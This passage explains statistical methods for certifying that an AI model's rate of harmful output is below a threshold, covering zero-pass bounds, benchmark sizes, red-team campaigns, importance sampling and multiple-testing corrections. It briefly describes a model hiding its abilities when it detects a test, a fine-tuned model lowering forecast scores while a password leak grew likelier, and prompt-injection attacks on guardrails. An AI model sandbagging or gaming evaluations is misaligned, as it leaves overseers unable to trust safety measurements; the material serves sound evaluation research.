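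Kaur sets r to 0.5 because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction in harm. The table compares her requirements with those for a zero-pass certificate.

| What a zero-pass result achieves | h = 1% | h = 0.1% | h = 0.01% | h = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies a rate below h at δ = 0.05 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Halves the odds (f = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
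| Cuts the odds tenfold (f = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold (f = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A certificate at δ = 0.05 can therefore be weaker evidence than it sounds. A model with a 1% pass rate has a 5% chance of no passes in 299 items, while a model with a 0.5% rate has only a 22% chance. The likelihood ratio is the false certification probability divided by the power, so this result lowers the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate only by a factor of 4.5.

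The two readings also differ for rarer harms. If a model passes none of 520 items, its upper bound is 0.57% regardless of which rates the evaluator is comparing. The likelihood ratio depends on those rates. It is 0.07 for 1% against 0.5%, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate, but 0.77 for 0.1% against 0.05%, which is almost no evidence.

The bound suits a certificate because it needs no prior odds or second rate, which the developer and the regulator might dispute. It is less suitable for estimating the pass rate when deciding whether to release a model. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using 95% upper bounds to be conservative can backfire in later calculations, and that priors meant to be neutral can conflict. After 520 items without a pass, a uniform prior gives an expected pass rate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard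 choice, gives 0.10%. The paper recommends a prior that contains real information about the risk. This is sound advice for a decision-maker, but a new model may have no track record on which to base such a prior.

### Rates that no feasible test can certify

If an evaluator can afford at most N independent items, Kaur's formula also gives the lowest unacceptable rate at which a zero-pass result could still be sufficient evidence:

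$$h_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln f}{N(1-r)}$$

With N = 100,000 and r = 0.5, halving the odds requires h to be at least 0.0014%, or about 1 in 72,000. Cutting them a hundredfold requires an h of at least about 1 in 11,000. Kaur argues that below this boundary, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. She does not claim that chemical, biological or nuclear misuse falls below it, because the base rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

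This limit depends on the budget. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, so short automated prompts can already reach Kaur's ceiling. Ten million independent prompts would lower the boundary a hundredfold, although it would be difficult to write that many different ones. For hacking tasks that each take an agent several hours, the budget allows a much smaller N, so the boundary is higher.

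Whether a test is feasible also depends on the grader. Counting borderline answers as passes raises the pass rate, which can make a behaviour frequent enough to test with a practical sample size. The certificate then covers this broader set of answers, so its threshold has to be chosen for that set.

### When one pass outweighs none

A single pass in n items has its own likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-h}{1-rh}\right)^{n-1}$$

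Kaur measures the strength of each result in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. A zero-pass result and a single pass carry equally strong evidence when

$$h \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

For 520 items and r = 0.5, this crossing rate is 0.133%. One pass is stronger evidence below that rate, and a zero-pass result is stronger above it. At h = 0.001%, one pass provides almost one bit of evidence and a zero-pass result provides 0.004 bits, a ratio of about 266. At h = 1%, one pass provides 2.8 bits and a zero-pass result provides 3.8.

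Kaur presents this reversal as a defence of benchmarks, since a result with no passes can outweigh a single pass. But at h = 1%, both results favour the lower rate. A model at 1% would pass about five of 520 items on average, and one at 0.5% would pass two or three, so a single pass is more likely at 0.5%. Kaur notes that a single pass favours the lower rate once h exceeds 0.267%, which is twice the crossing rate. A result with no passes therefore outweighs contrary evidence from a single pass only when h is between 0.133% and 0.267%.

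A reproducible pass also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no zero-pass result can rule out.

### Kaur's audit of benchmark sizes

Kaur applied these calculations to eight evaluation suites. The table shows what a zero-pass result would mean for five of them, assuming independent items.

| Suite | Items | 95% upper bound after no passes | Chance of no passes at a 1% rate | At a 0.1% rate | At a 0.01% rate |
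|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to certify a rate below 1% at δ = 0.05, and none is large enough for 0.1%. The suites are less useful for comparing models, since their power to detect a reduction from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for the SafetyBench subset, with HarmBench at 18.7%.

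In these calculations, only the number of items differs between suites. Kaur assumed the pass rates, applied the same ones to every suite and did not test any models. The audit therefore shows what conclusions a suite of each size could support, not how safe any model is or how good any benchmark is.

Two of the suites don't measure harmful output. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and designed to reveal needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Of the five suites in the table, AdvBench is the largest designed to elicit harmful answers, and it cannot certify a threshold below 0.57%.

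### More discriminating elicitation

A skilled red team, which tries by any available method to make the model misbehave, can provide more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

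In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model with probability q₁ = 0.9 and against an acceptable one with probability q₀ = 0.1. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts at h = 0.1%. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the campaign succeeds almost as often against acceptable models as against unsafe ones, and five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one does when q₀ is 0.1.

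The saving depends on knowing both probabilities. Estimating q₁ requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. A model that hides its abilities when it detects a test would make the true q₁ lower than the estimate. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers adapt each prompt to the previous answers.

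### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling estimates the original pass rate using samples from an altered source that produces more passes. It gives each pass less weight to correct for this. If the altered source makes a particular passing response a hundred times more likely, that response counts as a hundredth of a pass.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method to estimate how often a model answers a given prompt harmfully. They altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled its answers and reweighted them. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 0.01%.

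Their direct sampling shows why such small probabilities matter. When sampled once on each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Rephrasing a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is weak evidence of the pass rate over a distribution of prompts.

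The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable grader. The altered model must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can, or the estimate may miss some of the risk.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, changed the distribution of test items instead of the model. Their algorithm learns which items cause failures and samples those more often, which cut the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. They calculate that estimating a failure rate of 0.001% to within about a tenth of its value takes ten million ordinary samples. Certifying only that the rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 if there are no failures.

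This saving relies on failures being concentrated in a few recognisable kinds of item. Kim and colleagues tested variations of school mathematics problems, where a single value could account for most errors. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. They excluded model-template combinations with too few failures to study, and the algorithm learns nothing from a batch with no failures. It can therefore reduce the sampling needed to measure a known weakness, but it helps little after a result with no passes.

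### Extrapolating from near misses

Scores of 0 and 1 don't show how close a model came to misbehaving. Jones and colleagues instead measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response shows the behaviour. They converted each probability P to a score, −ln(−ln P), and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high. Extending a straight line through these points gives a forecast of the highest score in a larger set, such as 100,000 prompts when the test had 1,000.

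Over a range of test sizes, 72% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were. Underestimates, the more dangerous error, made up 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts are accurate enough to flag a prompt distribution that needs more testing, but they can't certify that a score is below a threshold, because the method puts no limit on the probability of an underestimate.

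The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested prompts and that these prompts include the most dangerous kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail badly on real user prompts. Using prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

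A rare but dangerous kind of prompt can cause this error. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. Under the zero-pass formula, a test needs 935 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Extrapolation can work without observing a failure, but the test must still be large enough to include the kinds of prompt that cause failures.

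Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated navigation task. The method requires scoring large sets of prompts during training, and the model might learn to lower its scores without becoming safer. In an early version without safeguards, the password forecasts became more accurate while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

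## Testing many models or many prompts on the same items

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator chose one model before drawing the items. Developers often run many candidates, such as training checkpoints, system prompts or fine-tunes, on the same test. The more candidates they run, the more likely it is that one scores low by luck.

The hypothesis class is the set of candidates that a claim covers, and N is the number of candidates in it. This section assumes that the evaluator fixes the class before testing, because candidates written in response to earlier scores need other methods.

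### The union bound

Suppose the evaluator certifies any member whose observed pass rate is at least γ below the threshold τ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single unsafe member (one whose true pass rate is at or above τ) scores that low with probability at most $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$. The union bound states that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of each. A class has at most N unsafe members, so

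$$\Pr(\text{some unsafe member is certified}) \le N e^{-2n\gamma^2}, \qquad \text{which is at most } \delta \text{ when} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2\gamma^2}$$

The union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent. This matters here because all the models or prompts are tested on the same items, so an easy set of items can raise many scores at once.

| Members, N | Items at a margin of 0.05 | Items for a 1% threshold, if the certified member passes none |
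|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 299 |
| 20 | 1,199 | 597 |
| 1,000 | 1,981 | 986 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,363 | 1,673 |

All figures use δ = 0.05. Testing a million members requires fewer than six times as many items as testing one, because the chance of a lucky score shrinks exponentially as items are added. At a margin of 0.05, adding 461 items makes a lucky score ten times less likely for each member, which offsets a tenfold increase in the number of members.

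The right-hand column comes from the exact binomial calculation with δ/N in place of δ, a substitution called the Bonferroni correction. *Multiple testing* (2026) states the correction in terms of p-values. A member's p-value is the chance that a model exactly at τ would score at least as low as that member did. Rejecting the hypothesis that every member is unsafe requires the smallest p-value to be at most δ/N.

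### Which claims need the correction

If 20 models all have a true pass rate of exactly τ, and each independently has a 5% chance of a false certificate, the chance of at least one false certificate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Using the corrected level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each model lowers it to 4.9%. Whether the evaluator needs this correction depends on the claim.

One possible claim is that every member is below τ. The evaluator makes it only if every member's own upper bound, calculated at the ordinary level δ, is below τ. This rule needs no correction. If the claim is false, at least one member is unsafe, and which one it is does not depend on the items drawn. Call it member j. Then

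$$\Pr(\text{all members are certified}) \le \Pr(\text{member } j \text{ is certified}) \le \delta$$

The result does not depend on the number of members. If all 20 models are at the threshold, a false claim requires all 20 to pass by luck at once. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that the researcher has only one opportunity to make the error, and adds that one could relax the level of each test to recover power. Relaxing the levels would be unsafe for a certificate, because if one model is at τ and the other 19 are far below it, the 19 will almost always pass their tests, and the chance of a false claim is almost exactly the level used for the remaining one.

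A larger class makes this claim harder to establish, because each safe member can fail its test by chance. The 82-item test from the earlier example has about an 81% chance of certifying a model with a 10% pass rate against a 20% threshold, but only a 1.3% chance of certifying all of 20 such models if their results are independent. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a paper on online product experiments, shows that when every test has to succeed, only the probability of a missed detection needs adjusting. Reducing each test's probability of failing to certify such a model to 0.2/20 = 0.01 raises the requirement from about 83 items to about 184 and gives at least an 80% chance of certifying all 20.

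A different claim is that the members that got certificates are below τ. This one is false if any unsafe member gets a certificate, so each unsafe member is another opportunity for error. With each test at level δ/N,

$$\Pr(\text{some unsafe member is certified}) \le \sum_{\text{unsafe } j} \Pr(\text{member } j \text{ is certified}) \le N \cdot \frac{\delta}{N} = \delta$$

The same correction is necessary to claim that the lowest scorer, chosen after scoring, is below τ. If every member answers the same number of items, the test certifies the lowest scorer whenever it certifies any member. In the example of 20 models at the threshold, an uncorrected test therefore certifies the lowest scorer 64% of the time. The correction works because falsely certifying the lowest scorer always means falsely certifying an unsafe member, and the inequality above already limits the chance of that.

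On a 100-item test with a 20% threshold and δ = 0.05, a model chosen in advance qualifies if it passes 13 items or fewer. The lowest scorer of 20 models qualifies only if it passes 9 or fewer. The model with 12 passes in the earlier example would qualify if the developer had tested it alone, but not if it was the lowest scorer of 20.

*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) objects to routine corrections, arguing that a researcher who uses one test for each conclusion needs no correction, even when drawing millions of conclusions from the same dataset. A regulator who decides separately on 20 models, all named beforehand, could accept this, since each unsafe model still has at most a 5% chance of being certified. But the argument doesn't cover a developer who tests 20 models and submits only the lowest scorer, because the scores determine which model is submitted.

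The developer can also avoid the correction by using the scores only to choose a model, then testing that model on new items. For 1,000 candidates and a margin of 0.05, this takes 600 new items plus the items used for screening, compared with 1,981 for certifying the lowest scorer directly. A poor screening test may pick a model that fails the second test, but it can't make the certificate invalid.

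### Twenty prompts for one guardrail

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to guardrails, which are language models that block or allow each input to another AI system. The guardrail's system prompt specifies what to block. An item here is an attack, and a pass means the guardrail let it through. The developer wants the prompt that allows the most harmless inputs among those certified to let through at most a set share of attacks.

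Their simpler procedure generates 20 prompts from training data. It then uses separate items to calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound for each prompt, at an error level of 0.10/20 = 0.005, and picks the most permissive of the certified prompts. The error level is divided by 20 because the procedure chooses a prompt after seeing the scores. They tested it on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the input, with two guardrail models, two datasets and thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

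The procedure certified a prompt in eight of these twelve settings. In all eight, the chosen prompt's miss rate on a third set of items was at or below the threshold.

The procedure can fail to certify any prompt if there are too few items or if none of the 20 prompts is good enough. The smaller dataset had only 149 attacks for certification. At a 10% threshold, a prompt could miss at most 5 of them, compared with 9 if the developer had tested only that prompt. The larger dataset had 903 attacks, and the correction lowered the highest permitted miss rate for a 20% threshold from 18.2% to 16.5%. With one of the guardrail models, the procedure found no prompt for the 20% threshold, but for the 30% threshold it chose one that missed 17% of the attacks in the final test. With a larger certification set, the procedure might have certified that prompt at 20%.

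### Certifying the highest achievable score

Safety evaluators often want to know how dangerous a model could become with the best available elicitation. Elicitation methods draw out a model's abilities, and include prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds (software that gives the model tools and manages its steps). The claim to certify is that no method in some class brings the pass rate to τ or above. Because this claim covers every method in the class, testing them all requires no correction for multiple comparisons. A red team that reports its highest-scoring prompt is also being cautious, since luck tends to inflate that score.

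*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies image classifiers in this way. An attacker makes small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it, and can choose settings such as the number and size of the steps. Each item is an image, and a pass means that the attack succeeded on an image the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly. The null hypothesis is that at least one setting has a success rate above τ. The paper proves that the largest p-value over all the settings is a valid p-value for this hypothesis, so the classifier qualifies only if every setting gives a p-value of at most δ.

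With 1,000 images, a threshold of 10% and δ = 0.05, certification under the exact binomial test requires every setting to succeed on at most 84 images. Dividing δ among 100 settings would lower this limit to about 70, making certification unnecessarily hard.

Running an attack at every setting takes a lot of computation, so PROSAC uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting to try. This search might miss the worst setting, so the guarantee requires a p-value below a level stricter than δ. However, the formula for that level contains unspecified constants, so an evaluator cannot calculate it. In a check on one classifier with 100 attack settings, the search gave a higher, and therefore more cautious, p-value than trying them all. The certificate covers only the chosen type of attack and the chosen limit on how much the image may change.

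For language models, the class can be far too large to test. There are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. At a margin of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the union bound requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(10^{100}/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 46{,}650$$

Each token in the prompt adds about 2,300 items to the required sample. With a sample of that total size, there is at least a 95% chance that no prompt's true pass rate exceeds its observed rate by 5 percentage points or more. An evaluator can therefore use any method to search for a prompt, then add 5 points to its observed rate to get a valid upper bound on its true rate.

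This does not bound the pass rate of the best prompt, which the search may have missed. The obstacle is finding the highest score among all 10¹⁰⁰ prompts. If the evaluator knew every score, 600 items would be enough for a valid certificate at an observed margin of 0.05. The extra items would only reduce the chance that a harmless prompt scores too high by luck.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the prompt that best fits given items is NP-hard, even for a single item, so no efficient algorithm can do it for every model unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and practical searches do find effective prompts. But an unsuccessful search doesn't show that no effective prompt exists.

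Yu and colleagues also give their own bound for all prompts up to a given length. For 20 tokens and the same margin, it requires about 779,000 items, roughly 17 times as many as the union bound. They establish a lower limit by constructing a model and an item distribution for which some prompt's observed score is almost certain to be badly misleading if the test has too few items for the prompt's length. With a 20-token prompt and 46 items, the observed and true scores can differ by 95 points. In both results, the required number of items grows in proportion to prompt length, so no general bound can avoid that dependence. Real models may be much less extreme than the constructed one.

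All these calculations apply the same prompt to every item, but a real attacker can try several on each. Jawad and colleagues tested this with 30 attacks, rewriting each in many ways and counting it as successful if the guardrail allowed any version. A guardrail prompt from a standard optimiser missed 37% of attacks in the ordinary test and 80% when the attacker had 40 tries. An evaluator can cover this kind of attack by listing the rewrites in advance and counting an item as passed if any of them succeeds. The list then counts as one member, and its pass rate is at least as high as that of any single rewrite.

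### Fine-tunes counted in bits

A class of fine-tunes is also finite, because a computer stores each one in a limited number of bits. With B bits there are at most 2ᴮ fine-tunes, so the union bound gives

$$n \ge \frac{B\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma^2}$$

At a margin of 0.05, each bit needed to specify a model or prompt adds about 139 items to the required sample. A small add-on to a model, with one million adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, would require 2.2 billion items. Fine-tuning all the weights of a model with seven billion parameters would require about 16 trillion. A test of 10,000 items can cover a class whose members are each specified by 67 bits, which is about eight characters of plain text.

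The bound is useless here because it counts every bit pattern as a separate chance for error. Many patterns produce models that behave alike, and the next section uses this similarity to reduce the count.

### Giving members unequal shares of δ

The Bonferroni correction divides δ equally, but the proof requires only that the shares add up to at most δ. An evaluator can instead give each member h a weight π(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and test that member at level δπ(h). The chance of any false certificate is then at most the sum of δπ(h), which is at most δ. The number of items needed to certify member h is

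$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\pi(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma^2}$$

With equal weights of 1/N, this is the earlier formula. Unequal weights, called a prior, reduce the number of items needed to certify some members and increase it for others. They also allow an infinite class, provided that its members can be listed one by one. The evaluator has to fix the weights before seeing the items but can choose the member afterwards. A badly chosen prior increases the number of items needed, but the certificate remains valid.

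Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, set each prompt's weight to the probability that a language model would write it after reading a short description of the task, so natural, short prompts get the largest weights. They tested this on prompts for detecting hate speech, where an error is a misclassified comment. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a weight of $e^{-17.4}$, while a long prompt optimised for accuracy had $e^{-83.3}$. At a margin of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 4,080 items for the short prompt and 17,250 for the long one.

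The best error bound they obtained was 46.8%, at 90% confidence, for a prompt whose error rate on separate test data was 11.2%. They acknowledge that this may be too loose to be useful. The bound is loose partly because it rests on only 160 comments and partly because of the inequality they chose. With the same figures, the Chernoff bound with δπ(h) in place of δ gives about 35%.

*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) applies the same kind of bound to quantised models, which store numbers at low precision to save memory. Low precision often makes different sets of model weights behave identically, so the paper adds together the weights that the prior assigns to all implementations with the same loss, a measure of error, on every possible input.

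In the simplest example, three implementations each have a weight of 1/3, and two of them behave identically. Their shared behaviour has a weight of 2/3, so it needs one bit fewer, which reduces the required sample by 139 items at a margin of 0.05. An exhaustive check of 1,024 tiny classifiers found three that made the same predictions on all 125 possible inputs. Pooling their weights reduced the number of bits needed from 10 to 8.4.

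The method was also applied to six small language models, using 530,000 text samples. For one model, the upper bound on prediction loss was 0.684 bits per token when counting every stored bit, 0.633 after compressing the model's description, and 0.602 after pooling. The bound improved for all six models, but the method still needed a huge test set for small models.

These bounds suit a developer who wants to certify the prompt or model it will deploy. They are much less useful for bounding what an attacker can elicit, because automated attacks can produce nonsense strings that a language model would almost never write. Such prompts have tiny weights, so the bound is loosest for some of the prompts that an evaluator most needs to rule out.

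### Limits for very flexible classes

Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, ask when data can show that no model in a class is accurate. They look for a lower bound on the smallest error rate that any model in the class could achieve, valid for any distribution of items. If failing an item counts as an error, one minus this bound is an upper bound on the highest pass rate in the class, which is what certification needs.

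Let M be the highest true pass rate of any member and M̂ the highest observed pass rate of any member on the n test items. Their simplest result becomes

$$M \le 1 - \delta(1 - \hat M) \qquad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta$$

If the highest observed rate is 15% and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 95.8%, which is far too high for a certificate. The sharper version for bounded scores gives an upper bound of 23.9% with 600 items, and this bound approaches the observed rate as the number of items grows.

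Neither version depends on the size of the class. The proof of the sharper version uses a member whose true pass rate is almost the highest in the class. The evaluator could in principle have named this member before drawing any items, and the highest observed rate is at least as high as this member's observed rate. This is the same argument used for claims about every member, and it also works with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is 17.6% for 90 passes in 600 items.

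M̂ is the maximum over the whole class, so if any member passes every test item, M̂ and the upper bound are both 100%. This is a problem for a class of all possible fine-tunes, which includes models that have memorised the answers to these particular items, even if none of them could answer new ones.

Müller and colleagues prove that for sufficiently flexible classes, no other method can do better. Imagine extending the test from n items to a much larger number K, and let M̂ₖ be the highest observed pass rate of any member on all K. Any valid upper bound U calculated from the first n items satisfies

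$$\Pr(U < \hat M_K) \le \delta + \frac{n^2}{2K}$$

The proof treats the K items as the entire population. The highest true pass rate in that population is M̂ₖ, so a valid bound calculated from n random draws falls below it with probability at most δ. Drawing with replacement differs from taking n distinct items only if some item comes up twice, which happens with probability at most n²/(2K).

With 600 items, K = 18 million and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 6%. Suppose the class is so flexible that, for any 18 million items, some member passes at least a share τ of them. Then no valid method can certify the class more than 6% of the time, even if every member's true pass rate is far below τ. A method that ignores the data and certifies at random 5% of the time would certify the class almost as often.

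For less flexible classes, which can fit every item in a test of size n but not in one much larger than n², a useful bound is sometimes possible. Müller and colleagues show that one is possible for functions that take a limited number of values, such as decision trees. No useful bound is possible for linear functions with many more than n coefficients.

These limits apply to claims about every fine-tune that could exist. An evaluator can make a narrower claim by fixing the training data, the method and the amount of computation before drawing the test items. The evaluator then tests only one resulting model, and 600 items are enough at an observed margin of 0.05. The certificate covers only that fine-tuning procedure and does not rule out that another would bring the pass rate above τ.

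## How localised complexity lowers the number of items

Combining the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality requires more items than necessary, for two reasons. Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary as much as possible, but a model with a low pass rate scores 0 on almost every item. The union bound adds up each model's chance of a lucky score as if no two models could be lucky together, but similar models tend to pass and fail the same items. Localised complexity measures the size of a hypothesis class by counting only models with low pass rates, or models close to a reference model, which can reduce the excess items from both causes.

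### Low pass rates fluctuate less

The scores of a member with true pass rate p have variance p(1 − p), which is at most p. As with a single model, the saving is largest when the certified member passes no items. In that case, using this variance reduces the number of items needed from the order of ln N/τ² to the order of ln N/τ. With 1,000 members, a 1% threshold and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires 49,518 items, while the exact calculation requires 986.

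Unsafe members with pass rates far above the threshold have larger variances, but they are much further from being certified. Suppose a member scores 2% on 500 items and the threshold is 10%. If its true rate were 10%, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points, and the score would be 6 standard errors below the true rate. If its true rate were 40%, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the score would be 17 standard errors below the true rate. The standard error grows at most with the square root of the pass rate, while the distance to the observed score grows almost in proportion to the pass rate. Unsafe members close to the threshold therefore account for nearly all the risk of a false certificate.

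### Measuring a class without counting it

The exact calculation works through the members one by one, which is impossible if there are infinitely many. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, replace the count with a quantity called the Rademacher average. Let f(Xᵢ) be the score of member f on item i, and flip a fair coin for each item, with σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The Rademacher average of a class F is

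$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(X_i)\right]$$

The Rademacher average of a class measures how closely the best-matching member's passes line up with random coin flips, one per item. For a class with one member, the average is zero. If, for every set of flips, some member passes exactly the items whose coins landed heads, the average is 1/2. The largest gap between true and observed pass rates in the class is, on average, at most twice the Rademacher average.

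The local Rademacher average includes only members whose true pass rate p(f) is at most r. Bartlett and colleagues bound it from above by a function ψ(r) that is "sub-root", which means that it is non-negative, never decreases, and grows no faster than the square root of r (formally, ψ(r)/√r never increases). Unless it is zero everywhere, such a curve crosses the straight line y = r at exactly one positive point, the fixed point r*:

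$$\psi(r^*) = r^*$$

The bound on chance fluctuations is larger than the pass rate below r* and smaller above it. The fixed point r* is therefore roughly the lowest pass rate that a test of this size can distinguish from zero for every member at once.

Their Corollary 3.5 turns r* into a guarantee. Let q(f) be the observed pass rate of member f. For any K > 1 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every member of the class satisfies

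$$p(f) \le \frac{K}{K-1}\,q(f) + 704K r^* + \frac{(11+26K)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

An evaluator can pick any member after scoring and certify it if the right-hand side is below τ. A larger K keeps the first term closer to the observed rate but increases the other two.

### Slicing and reweighting

The proof exploits the same contrast between a square root and a straight line. It has four steps.

1. Sort the members into slices by true pass rate: up to r, from r to 4r, from 4r to 16r, and so on. Only the proof uses these slices, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which slice a member belongs to.
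2. Multiply all scores in a slice by a weight, which is 1 for the lowest slice, 1/4 for the next and 1/16 for the one after that. A member with a pass rate of 4r has a variance of at most 4r, and multiplying its scores by 1/4 cuts this to r/4. After weighting, no member's variance exceeds r.
3. Apply Talagrand's inequality, which limits how far the largest gap between true and observed averages can rise above its expected value when all the variances are small. To bound the expected value, add up the local Rademacher averages of the slices. Each slice extends to four times the pass rate of the one below, so the bound on its local average at most doubles, while its weight falls by a factor of four. The contributions shrink by half from slice to slice, and their total is at most 5ψ(r).
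4. Choose r so that the largest weighted gap is at most r/(4K), then undo the weights. For a member above the lowest slice, the gap is now at most p(f)/K. Rearranging p(f) ≤ q(f) + p(f)/K gives the first term of the corollary. For a member in the lowest slice, the gap is at most r/(4K), which leads to the other two terms.

The constant 704 comes from losses in the derivation. The factor of 5 from the slices, the factor of 2 from the Rademacher average and a small allowance multiply to 11. Solving for r squares the 11 and multiplies the result by 4, which gives 484 of the 704.

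The second part of Bartlett and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 is a sharper version. It adds scaled-down copies of every member to the class instead of using many slices, so that members with high pass rates have a representative among those with low variance. This lowers the constant 704 to 6 and the constant 26 to 5, provided that ψ also bounds the enlarged class.

### The bounds applied to 1,000 prompts

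Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and wants to certify one that scored 2% against a threshold of 10%, with δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1000/0.05)}{2 \times 0.08^2} = \frac{9.90}{0.0128}, \quad \text{or 774 items}$$

The Chernoff bound replaces the denominator with kl(0.02, 0.10) = 0.0513, which lowers the requirement to 194 items. Under the exact binomial calculation, 161 items are enough if there are at most 3 passes, and 180 are enough if there are at most 4.

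The corollary first needs a value for r*. For a finite class, a version of Bernstein's inequality for the largest of N averages gives

$$\psi(r) = \sqrt{\frac{2r\ln N}{n}} + \frac{\ln N}{3n}, \qquad r^* \approx \frac{2.62\ln N}{n} = \frac{18.1}{n}$$

With K = 2, the first term of the corollary is 2 × 2% = 4%, which leaves 6 percentage points for the other two. The requirement is

$$\frac{1408 \times 18.1}{n} + \frac{63 \times 3.00}{n} \le 0.06, \qquad n \gtrsim 430{,}000$$

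With the sharper constants, it is

$$\frac{12 \times 18.1}{n} + \frac{21 \times 3.00}{n} \le 0.06, \qquad n \gtrsim 4{,}700$$

No other value of K lowers either figure by more than 2%.

| Method | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Chernoff bound with a union bound | 194 |
| Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound | 774 |
| Local Rademacher bound, sharper constants | about 4,700 |
| Local Rademacher bound, Corollary 3.5 as printed | about 430,000 |

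The local Rademacher bound has the better rate, because r* shrinks like 1/n, but its constants outweigh that advantage here. It also can't improve much on the Chernoff bound, which already uses the variance of a member at the threshold. For a finite list of prompts or models, the evaluator should therefore use the exact binomial calculation with a union bound.

Bartlett and colleagues say there is no reason to think the constants in a related theorem are optimal. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) presents the method as a general recipe for finding how fast a trained model's error shrinks as data accumulate, and leaves most constants unspecified. This is enough to predict how the required number of items will grow, but not to calculate the specific number needed for a certificate.

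### Classes with infinitely many members

A union bound that splits δ equally gives no guarantee for an infinite class, but the Rademacher average of such a class can still be small. One common measure of an infinite class is its VC dimension, v, which is the largest number of items that its members can score in every possible combination of passes and failures. Without localisation, the error is of order √(v/n). Bartlett and colleagues show that localisation reduces it to order v ln(n/v)/n for members with low pass rates.

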